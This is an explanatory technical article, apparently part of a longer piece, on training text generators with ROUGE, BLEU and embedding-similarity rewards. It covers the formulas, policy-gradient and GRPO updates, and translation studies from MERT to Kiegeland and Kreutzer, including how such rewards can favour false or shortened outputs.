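# Training text generators to match reference texts: ROUGE, BLEU and embedding similarity as rewards

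## How resemblance to a reference text becomes a training reward

A text generator is a program that writes text in response to an input: a translation of a sentence, a summary of an article, an answer to a question. Nearly all current ones are neural networks that write one word at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one, and goes on from there. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters for what follows.)

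Developers train text generators on pairs of an input and a *reference text*, which is an output that a person, or nowadays often another model, wrote for that input. They usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the generator to predict the reference text word by word. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes its own output, a formula scores how closely that output resembles the reference text, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A score used this way is a *reference-similarity reward*.

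Rewarding resemblance is attractive because, once the reference texts exist, a computer can score millions of outputs at almost no cost, without anyone having to grade them. But a text can resemble a good text without being good, and training will reinforce whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the text.

### What word-by-word training leaves out

Write $x$ for the input, $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$ for the words of the reference text, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the network computes with its current weights $\theta$. SFT, which older papers call maximum-likelihood training or teacher forcing, minimizes

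$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x).$$

The loss is small when the network gives each reference word a high probability, provided that all the earlier words are already in place.

During training, the network always predicts the next word from correct preceding words, which causes problems when it has to write on its own. Suppose the reference summary of a news article reads "the minister resigned after the vote". To learn the fourth word, the network receives "the minister resigned", and training raises the probability of "after". In use there is no reference text, so the network must continue from its own words. If it has begun "the minister after", it is in a position that training never covered, and one mistake makes the next more likely. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training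 with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

Ranzato and colleagues point out a problem with the obvious fix, which is to feed the network some of its own words during training while keeping the reference text as the target. The target does not depend on what the network has written. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk" so far. The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the network towards writing "walk" twice.

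The SFT loss also doesn't match the scores researchers use to judge the finished system. They typically grade a summarizer by ROUGE and a translator by BLEU, and both scores apply to a whole output. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, observe that an article has many valid summaries, which differ in wording and sentence order. ROUGE allows for some of that variety, while the SFT loss gives credit at each position only for the word in the reference text. The argument is that a summarizer judged by ROUGE should also be trained on it.

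### Counting shared words: ROUGE and BLEU

Both scores count *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive words. ROUGE dates from 2004, when Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed a family of scores for comparing machine summaries with human ones. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference text's n-grams that also occur in the output:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{out}}(g),\, \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)},$$

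where $g$ runs over the n-grams of the reference text. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. With several reference texts, the output keeps its best score against any one of them.

This is a *recall* score, because it measures how much of the reference text the output recovers. Recall alone makes a poor reward, since a longer output has more chances to match. "The minister resigned before and after the vote" contains every word of the reference and has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1.0. Dividing the matches by the number of n-grams in the output gives *precision*, which is 6/8 in this example. Many later users of ROUGE therefore report the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if precision $P$ and recall $R$ are both high. The example's F1 score is 0.86.

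ROUGE-L drops the fixed run length. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and an output of $n$ words,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{R+\beta^2 P},$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of recall and $\beta = 1$ gives F1. Lin's own motive was word order. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2, because each shares only the pair "the gunman". ROUGE-L separates them, at 0.75 and 0.5.

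In the minister example, three outputs can be compared with the reference "the minister resigned after the vote". The first, "the the minister vote after resigned", scrambles the reference's words. The second, "the minister resigned before the vote", is false. The third, "she stepped down once parliament had voted", is a fair paraphrase.

The scramble contains all six words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 6/6. It keeps only one of the reference's five word pairs, "the minister", so its ROUGE-2 is 1/5. Its longest common subsequence with the reference is three words long (for example, "the minister resigned"), so its ROUGE-L is 3/6. The false sentence differs from the reference in one word. It scores 5/6 on ROUGE-1, 3/5 on ROUGE-2 (matching "the minister", "minister resigned" and "the vote") and 5/6 on ROUGE-L. Both outputs are as long as the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are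 equal. The paraphrase shares no words with the reference.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the the minister vote after resigned | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| the minister resigned before the vote | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| she stepped down once parliament had voted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A stemmer, which reduces words to their roots, would let "voted" match "vote", but this would raise the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 recall only to 1/6. The paraphrase is the only output that is both grammatical and true, yet it comes last on all three scores. Which of the other two outputs comes first depends on the score.

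BLEU comes from machine translation and is two years older than ROUGE. It starts from precision. In the notation of Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. With equal weights $w_n = 1/4$, the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Each occurrence of an n-gram in the reference can match only once, so if the reference contains "the" twice, the output "the the the the the the" has a word precision of 2/6. Without this limit, it would be 6/6.

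The factor BP is the brevity penalty. It is needed because precision has the opposite weakness to recall, and a short, safe output can score perfectly. Every word sequence in "The minister resigned after" appears in the reference, so its four precisions are all 1. But it has four words and the reference has six, so BP is $e^{1-6/4}$ and BLEU is 0.61.

BLEU uses a geometric mean of precisions, so it is zero whenever one of them is zero. Researchers originally computed it over a whole test set, where some four-word run always matches, but a single sentence often has no such match. The false sentence about the minister gets five of its six words right and still has a BLEU of zero. Training needs a score for each output, so Chang and colleagues smooth the counts. A common form of smoothing adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of the precisions for runs of two or more words. This gives the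 false sentence 0.49 and the scramble 0.36, while the paraphrase stays at zero.

More reference texts would help. The paraphrase "she stepped down once parliament had voted" would score 1 if it were among the references, but nobody can list every good way of saying something.

### Comparing vectors: BERTScore and sentence embeddings

Embedding similarity tries to give credit for meaning where the words differ. An *embedding* is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a neural network computes for a word or a text. Training arranges these vectors so that items with similar uses lie in similar directions. The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$,

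$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, apply the cosine word by word. Their complaint about n-grams is the complaint about the minister. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead passes each text through BERT, a language network that computes a vector for every word in the light of the words around it. It then pairs each word with its most similar counterpart in the other text and averages the cosines. With vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the reference $x$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ for the output $\hat{x}$, all scaled to length 1,

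$$R = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|} \sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The structure is the same as ROUGE-1's, but matches are graded instead of yes-or-no. The paraphrase about the minister now gets some credit for matching "voted" with "vote" and "stepped down" with "resigned".

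The false sentence probably scores even higher. "Before" and "after" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be close. Suppose, for illustration, that their cosine is 0.8 and that the other five words match almost perfectly. Recall is then about (5 + 0.8)/6, or 0.97. A paraphrase in which the best match for each reference word averaged 0.6 would have a recall of 0.6. Averaging over words dilutes the effect of the one word that determines whether the sentence is true. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that counts rare words more heavily, but "after" is a common word, so here the weighting would dilute its effect further.

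In practice, BERTScores also fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues spread them out by computing the average score $b$ of randomly paired sentences and replacing $R$ with $(R-b)/(1-b)$, and likewise for $P$ and $F$. They do this only to make the scores easier to read, and it doesn't change the ranking of outputs.

The other common design computes one vector for the whole text. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) averages BERT's word vectors into a single sentence vector and compares two sentences by cosine. Averaging the raw vectors works badly because BERT's original training doesn't make such averages comparable. The paper therefore trains the network further on pairs of sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, until sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. The reward is $\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v})$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the output's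 vector and $\mathbf{v}$ is the reference text's vector. It is quick to compute, and the reference's vector needs computing only once. But the network condenses each text separately, so the reward can't reflect details that the vectors leave out. Neural metrics trained on human quality ratings, such as COMET in translation, move further from counting words.

### From a score to an update

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. ROUGE seems to provide no gradient, because the score of a particular string of words does not depend on the weights, as Lemberger (2020) explains in *Deep Learning Models for Automatic Summarization*. For example, if "the minister resigned before the vote" has a ROUGE-2 of 0.6, it still has that score after a weight changes.

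What does change is the probability of writing that sentence. So the trick is to maximize the *expected* score. From here on it helps to think of the network as a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs. Suppose a policy writes the false sentence half the time, the paraphrase 40% of the time and the scramble 10% of the time. Its expected ROUGE-2 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32. Move a tenth of the probability from the paraphrase to the false sentence and the expected score rises smoothly to 0.38. For a reward $r(y)$ the expected reward is

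$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y),$$

and, because $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. Nothing in it requires a derivative of $r$, which could be any number that a program attaches to a text. Nobody can sum over all possible sentences, but the right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so one can sample an output, score it, and use $r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ as an estimate. The algorithm that does so is REINFORCE. (Minimum risk training, a relative that translation researchers favour, minimizes an expected loss over a set of candidate outputs.)

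The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the gradient SFT would use if $y$ were the reference text. Ranzato and colleagues stress this reading, in which each sampled word stands in for the correct word and the reward determines how hard training pushes towards it. This removes exposure bias, because the policy now trains on its own words, but those words are no longer guaranteed to be any good. A policy with random weights would have to find a decent sentence by chance among some $10{,}000^{T}$ strings of $T$ words, so this kind of training normally starts from an SFT model.

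One difficulty remains. ROUGE is never negative, so plain REINFORCE pushes up every sampled output that shares anything with the reference, bad ones included, and relies on good outputs getting pushed harder. With few samples the result is very noisy. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof that this does no harm on average. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output,

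$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

since probabilities always sum to 1. The expected gradient is the same as before, and a well-chosen baseline makes the estimate much less noisy.

Rennie and colleagues' choice of baseline is the score of the policy's own *greedy* output $\hat{y}$, the text it writes when it takes the most probable word at every step. The update becomes

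$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(r(y) - r(\hat{y})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Training raises the probability of a sampled output if it scores higher than the greedy output and lowers it if it scores lower. The method is called self-critical training because the model's own greedy output serves as the baseline, so no extra network is needed to estimate one. Paulus and colleagues extended it to summarization.

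In the minister example, if the greedy output is the false sentence and the sample is the scramble, the weight on the update under ROUGE-2 is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and training makes the scramble less likely. Under ROUGE-1 the weight is 1.0 − 0.83 = +0.17, and training makes the scramble more likely. If a better policy's greedy output is the paraphrase, the ROUGE-2 baseline is zero. A sample of the false sentence then gets a weight of +0.6, so training pulls the policy away from a true summary and towards a false one.

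The example is contrived. Good summaries usually share more words with the reference text than bad ones do. Updates also act only on outputs that the policy samples. A competent SFT model will hardly ever write "the the minister vote after resigned", so that string's perfect ROUGE-1 score does no damage unless training first shifts the policy towards producing similar strings.

### Scoring outputs in groups

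Most of the recent work on large language models uses a different baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same input (64 of them, in that paper), and each output's reward enters the update relative to the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}.$$

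Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $A_i$ is the *advantage* of output $i$. In the basic version, every word of an output receives the same advantage, so training makes a good word in a bad sentence less likely along with the rest. The method replaces proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network of similar size just to estimate the baseline.

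From PPO it keeps a limit on the size of each step. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of word $t$ in output $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample. GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\, A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a word in a successful output by more than a fifth does not increase the objective further until the policy draws fresh samples. Most recipes also subtract a KL penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy, usually the SFT model. PPO recipes commonly subtract this penalty from the reward at each word, while *DeepSeekMath* includes it in the loss.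 *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) omits it so that the policy can explore more freely.

The reward $r_i$ can come from any scoring function. In mathematics it often comes from a checker, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), where an output gets 1 if its answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Chang and colleagues use BLEU as the reward. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, use ROUGE-L in one set of runs and BERTScore in another. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, train models to speak as film characters. One of their four rewards is the BERTScore F1 between the model's line and the reference line,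 clipped to between 0 and 1.

If the three sentences about the minister form a group, their advantages are as follows.

| Output | With ROUGE-1 | With ROUGE-2 | With ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the the minister vote after resigned | +0.89 | −0.27 | +0.16 |
| the minister resigned before the vote | +0.51 | +1.34 | +1.14 |
| she stepped down once parliament had voted | −1.40 | −1.07 | −1.30 |

Under each of these rewards, the update makes the false sentence more likely and the true paraphrase less likely. The scramble becomes more likely under ROUGE-1, slightly more likely under ROUGE-L and less likely under ROUGE-2. These results depend heavily on which outputs are in the group. If the false sentence is removed, the scramble's advantage is +1 under all three scores, because it is then compared only with the paraphrase, which scores lower.

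That last figure also shows that dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards. The two remaining sentences differ by a full point in ROUGE-1 and by 0.2 in ROUGE-2, yet the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, with right-or-wrong rewards, questions on which nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail have a small standard deviation and so produce large advantages.

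This effect reaches more groups when the reward is a similarity score. Four outputs with BERTScores of 0.91, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.93 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as if they had scored 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Rescaling the scores to spread them out changes nothing, because the normalization undoes it. A checker that marks all four outputs correct produces no update, but similarity scores are almost never all equal, so nearly every group changes the policy, even when the differences are too small to mean anything.

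## Translation systems trained on BLEU, 2003 to 2021

Translation researchers tuned systems to BLEU long before anyone built a neural translator. A statistical translation system of the early 2000s ranked each candidate translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ by a weighted sum,

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, h_k(x, y),$$

where the features $h_k$ measured such things as how fluent the candidate was, how well its phrases matched known translations, and how many words it had. Someone had to choose the weights $\lambda_k$. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, chose the ones that gave the system's top-ranked translations the best score on a set of sentences with reference texts. The usual score was BLEU.

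The search works on lists of candidate translations. If all weights but one stay fixed, each candidate's score is a straight line in the remaining weight, and the top-ranked candidate changes only where two lines cross. Between crossings the output stays the same, and so does BLEU. The procedure can therefore compute BLEU exactly for every value of that weight. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008) calls the result an error surface. The procedure keeps the best value, moves to the next weight, and eventually retranslates the sentences to get new candidates. Neubig and Watanabe, in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe tuning for accuracy as a basic part of nearly every statistical system.

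With a handful of weights, tuning could do little more than reorder candidates that the system already produced. Even so, it had side effects.

### Short translations

Minimum error rate training did not scale to hundreds or thousands of weights, so researchers turned to methods that did. One of them, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), compares two candidate translations of the same sentence and trains the weights so that the one with the higher BLEU scores higher. PRO evaluates each sentence separately, so it uses BLEU+1, a version of BLEU with add-one smoothing, which PRO applies to single words as well as longer sequences.

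Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, found that Arabic–English systems tuned on sentence-level BLEU+1 produced translations 2 to 5% shorter than the reference texts. They attributed much of the shortening to BLEU+1's smoothing. Adding 1 to the matches amounts to assuming that the reference text has one more word that the output gets right, but the brevity penalty still uses the reference's original length.

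A small change to BLEU+1's brevity penalty can determine whether deleting a wrong word raises or lowers the score. For example, if the reference text has ten words and an output gets the first nine right and the tenth wrong, the output scores 0.893. Deleting the wrong word raises the score to 0.895. If the brevity penalty is calculated with one word added to the reference length, the full output scores 0.808 and the shortened one scores 0.801.

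The other cause is scoring sentences in isolation. BLEU over a whole test set compares the total length of the translations with that of the references, so a translation that is one word too long offsets one that is one word too short. Sentence-level BLEU penalizes the short translation and gives the long one no credit for its extra word.

To test these explanations, Nakov and colleagues changed one part at a time. Adding 1 to the reference length made the output about 99% of the right length. Replacing BLEU+1 with a BLEU computed over many sentences brought it to 100% on all three tuning sets. When they used BLEU+1 with a different tuning method that normally had no length problem, its translations became shorter too. The score therefore caused most of the problem, although the tuner contributed. The tuner did optimize the score successfully, since systems tuned on BLEU+1 had the highest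 average sentence-level BLEU on the tuning data.

The repairs gained at most 0.65 BLEU on test data, and the experiments don't show whether readers would have noticed the improvement. Besides translations that were too short, PRO could also produce pathologically long ones, as Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) note in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*.

### MIXER: a gradual switch to reinforcement learning

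A neural translator has millions of weights and produces its output word by word, so a BLEU reward can change far more than the order of a list of candidate translations. Training is also harder to start. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge from random weights in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, starts from an SFT model and applies reinforcement learning to the end of each sentence first, then gradually extends it back to the beginning.

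1. Train the network by SFT alone for several epochs (passes through the data).
2. For each sentence, keep the SFT loss on all words except the last two or three. The network reads the reference text up to that point and writes the ending itself. The BLEU of the whole sentence is the reward for those last words.
3. After a few more epochs, let the network write another two or three words, and repeat until it writes the entire sentence.

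Early in training, most of the sentence is correct by construction, and the network has to explore only a few words. The gradual schedule was essential, because training again failed to make progress when Ranzato and colleagues combined the two losses without it. The baseline is a small linear regression that predicts the reward from the network's internal state.

On German–English subtitles of TED talks, BLEU rose from 17.74 with SFT to 20.73 with MIXER. The half-measure described earlier, in which the network receives some of its own words as input while the reference text remains the target, reached 20.12, about four-fifths of the improvement, without any BLEU reward. Practice with its own words may therefore have improved the translator more than the BLEU reward did. In headline writing, however, the half-measure did slightly worse than SFT on ROUGE-2 (12.18 against 13.01), while MIXER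 reached 16.22.

In the headline experiments, the gains also depended closely on the score used for training. The SFT model had a BLEU of 8.16. Training on BLEU raised this to 9.32, but training on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80. If both scores measured headline quality, improving one should not have lowered the other so much. Ranzato and colleagues had no human ratings to determine which model wrote the better headlines.

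### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, train on a set of candidates at once. For each source sentence the network samples up to 100 translations. The procedure removes duplicates, adds the reference text, and computes a loss $\Delta(y, y^*)$ for each candidate, normally its smoothed sentence-level BLEU with a minus sign. Training minimizes the *risk*, a weighted average of these losses over the set $S$:

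$$\tilde{R}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \Delta(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

In the paper's illustration, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. A network that gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a risk of −0.50. Moving the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers the risk to −0.83.

The exponent $\alpha$ flattens the weights. Shen and colleagues found that 0.005 worked well and 0.1 badly. At 0.005, a candidate a million times less probable than another still gets 93% of its weight, so unlikely translations count almost as much as likely ones. Writing $r = -\Delta$ for the reward and $\bar{r}$ for its average under $Q$, the update is

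$$-\nabla_\theta \tilde{R} = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Each candidate competes with the average of its set, much as in GRPO, but without the division by the standard deviation.

On five Chinese–English test sets, the method raised an SFT model's score by 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU. Scores rose much less for English–French (from 29.88 to 31.30) and English–German (from 16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the Chinese–English data had four reference texts per sentence instead of one, and Chinese is further from English than French or German is.

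Two human evaluators also compared the systems' translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had written them. One preferred the BLEU-trained system on 54 sentences and the SFT system on 22, and the other preferred the BLEU-trained system by 53 to 25. With so few sentences, the size of the preference is uncertain, but chance would rarely produce a split that wide. In one example, the SFT system wrongly said a delegation included two Chinese members and left out two Senate assistants, while the BLEU-trained system got both details right.

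BLEU was a better training target than the other metrics. Training on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference text, slightly lowered BLEU and sharply lowered a third score, NIST. Training on a score also isn't necessarily the best way to improve it. Training on TER improved TER from 60.85 to 53.83 (lower is better), but training on BLEU improved it slightly more, to 53.48.

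Other teams adopted the method. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used it with smoothed BLEU and only 20 samples per sentence, and *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) applied it to neural metrics.

### Google's human test

The translation systems in these experiments were weak by later standards. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tried a reward for similarity to reference translations on a much stronger system, which Google was building to replace its statistical one.

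They did not use BLEU as the reward, because it behaves badly on single sentences. Their substitute, GLEU, pools all runs of one to four words and counts the matches between output and reference text:

$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matches}}{\text{n-grams in output}},\ \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{n-grams in reference}}\right).$$

The first fraction is precision and the second is recall. Because GLEU pools the n-gram counts, a sentence with no matching four-word run can still score above zero, so GLEU needs no smoothing. "The minister resigned before the vote" matches 9 of the 18 n-grams in "the minister resigned after the vote" and scores 0.5, while unsmoothed BLEU gives it 0. Taking the minimum replaces the brevity penalty, since short outputs lose recall and long ones lose precision. In the ten-word example above, the output scores 30/34 whether the wrong last word is kept or deleted,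 so a system can't raise its score by dropping the word.

Training began with SFT until the model stopped improving, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors for English–French. A further three days of refinement then maximized

$$O_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\, O_{\text{SFT}} + O_{\text{RL}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.017,$$

where $O_{\text{SFT}}$ is the log-probability of the reference text and $O_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected GLEU. The baseline was the average reward of 15 samples. The SFT term steadied the training. Its weight is less tiny than it looks, because the log-probability of a sentence can run to tens while GLEU never exceeds 1. Summarization researchers soon adopted similar mixtures.

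| Test BLEU | SFT only | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, eight models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, eight models combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |

The reward improved French translations but had almost no effect on German ones. Part of the French gain was also available without reinforcement learning, from two hand-written rules that Google's system used when searching for a translation. One rule corrected for length, and the other penalized translations that skipped parts of the source. On development data, the rules raised the SFT model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU but raised the model refined with reinforcement learning only from 32.0 to 32.2, which reduced the advantage of reinforcement learning from 1.7 BLEU to 0.8. Wu and colleagues suggest that refinement had already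 taught the model to cover the whole source sentence.

Raters fluent in English and French then saw French translations of 500 English sentences side by side and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| System | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, eight models, SFT only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, eight models, after refinement | 41.16 | 4.44 |
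| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Refinement raised the BLEU score by 0.81, but the raters saw no improvement. The paper suggests that 500 sentences may be too small a sample, that 0.81 BLEU may be too small a change for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match how people judge quality.

The other rows allow a rough check. The statistical system and the SFT ensemble differ by 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 points of human score. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should raise the human score by about 0.14 points. If the ratings of two translations of the same sentence typically differ by about a point, the standard error over 500 sentences is about 0.045, so a real gain of 0.14 would probably have shown. This counts somewhat against the first two explanations. But the rate comes from two very different kinds of system, and a BLEU point gained through better architecture may not raise the human score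 by the same amount as one gained by training on something close to BLEU. That possibility is a version of the third explanation.

The result doesn't contradict the judgments of Shen and colleagues' evaluators, who were assessing a gain several times larger over a weaker model. But it led Wu and colleagues at Google to doubt that reinforcement learning improved anything except BLEU, so they left it out of their experiments on production data.

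### Was it the reward at all?

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Wu, Tian and colleagues called the training unstable, but they reported a record result on a standard Chinese–English test after choosing the baseline and reward carefully.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They argued that much of the gain might have nothing to do with what the reward measured. A trained translation model usually puts most of its probability on a few words, so it mostly samples those words. If rewards are always positive, training reinforces whatever the model samples, and the words that were already likely become more likely. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

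This is consistent with the proof that a constant reward has no effect on average. Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 0.9 and every sample earns a reward of 1. Nine times in ten, the model samples that word, and the update raises its score in proportion to 0.1. One time in ten, the model samples something else, and the update lowers the likely word's score in proportion to 0.9. These changes cancel in the long run, but the same context rarely appears more than a handful of times in training, so the scores of most likely words go up.

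Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single word to test whether a better word could overtake the most probable one. They took the starting probabilities from a real translation system and gave a reward of 2 for the correct word, 1 for the ten words that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. Even with a learning rate far above normal, the correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed in a million steps. In the real system, when the correct word was not already first, it was fourth or lower about half the time.

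They tested a full German–English system by training it once with a BLEU-based reward and once with a reward of 1 for every output.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 30.31 |
| BLEU-based reward | 30.73 |
| Constant reward | 30.72 |

A reward with no information did as well as BLEU, which is strong evidence that the information in BLEU did not produce the gain in this run. But the total gain was only 0.4, and the result is weaker evidence about larger gains. It is also unclear how sharpening the model's word probabilities would raise BLEU, since the most probable word stays the same. Choshen and colleagues nevertheless believe that the improvements in their translation experiments came from side effects such as peakiness, not from the reward.

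They also proved that minimum risk training, in the form Shen and colleagues use, does not maximize the expected reward. In their three-outcome counterexample, the best parameter value is 0.25, but training settles near 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.560, so the proof does not show that the method works badly.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the model in the earlier experiment had little left to learn from the reward. They trained two German–English translation models using BLEU on TED talks as the reward. One had already learned from those talks through SFT, while the other had learned from a different collection of texts and had to adapt to the talks.

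| Training | Already trained on the talks | Trained on other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU, average reward as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| SFT on the talks | – | 29.38 |

Every method improved the first translator by about half a point or less, as Choshen and colleagues would have expected. BLEU rewards improved the second by up to 6.7 points. The constant reward produced no gain there, even though it sharpened the model's preferences at least as much, so sharpening can't explain the difference. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer subtracted the average reward as a baseline, the second translator gained 4.2 points instead of 2.3.

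The two papers still disagree about how much a constant reward raises BLEU. Choshen and colleagues gained 0.4 BLEU, while Kiegeland and Kreutzer, using different data, gained almost nothing. Neither paper used human ratings, so their results address only whether the reward can raise BLEU and leave open Google's question of whether readers benefit.

Ordinary SFT on the talks, shown in the last row of the table, beat every form of reinforcement learning by at least two points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer were using BLEU to stand in for human feedback, not trying to beat SFT. They see the promise of reinforcement learning in settings where people can judge translations but nobody has written reference texts. A BLEU reward requires reference texts, so anyone who can compute it could train on those texts directly instead.

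## Summarization and question answering trained on word overlap, 2017 to 2021

A news article has far more good summaries than a sentence has good translations, so a summarizer can benefit more from a reward that tolerates different wording. It can also make more mistakes, because a summary usually runs to several sentences. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce trained a summarizer on ROUGE and asked people to rate its summaries.

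### High ROUGE, low readability

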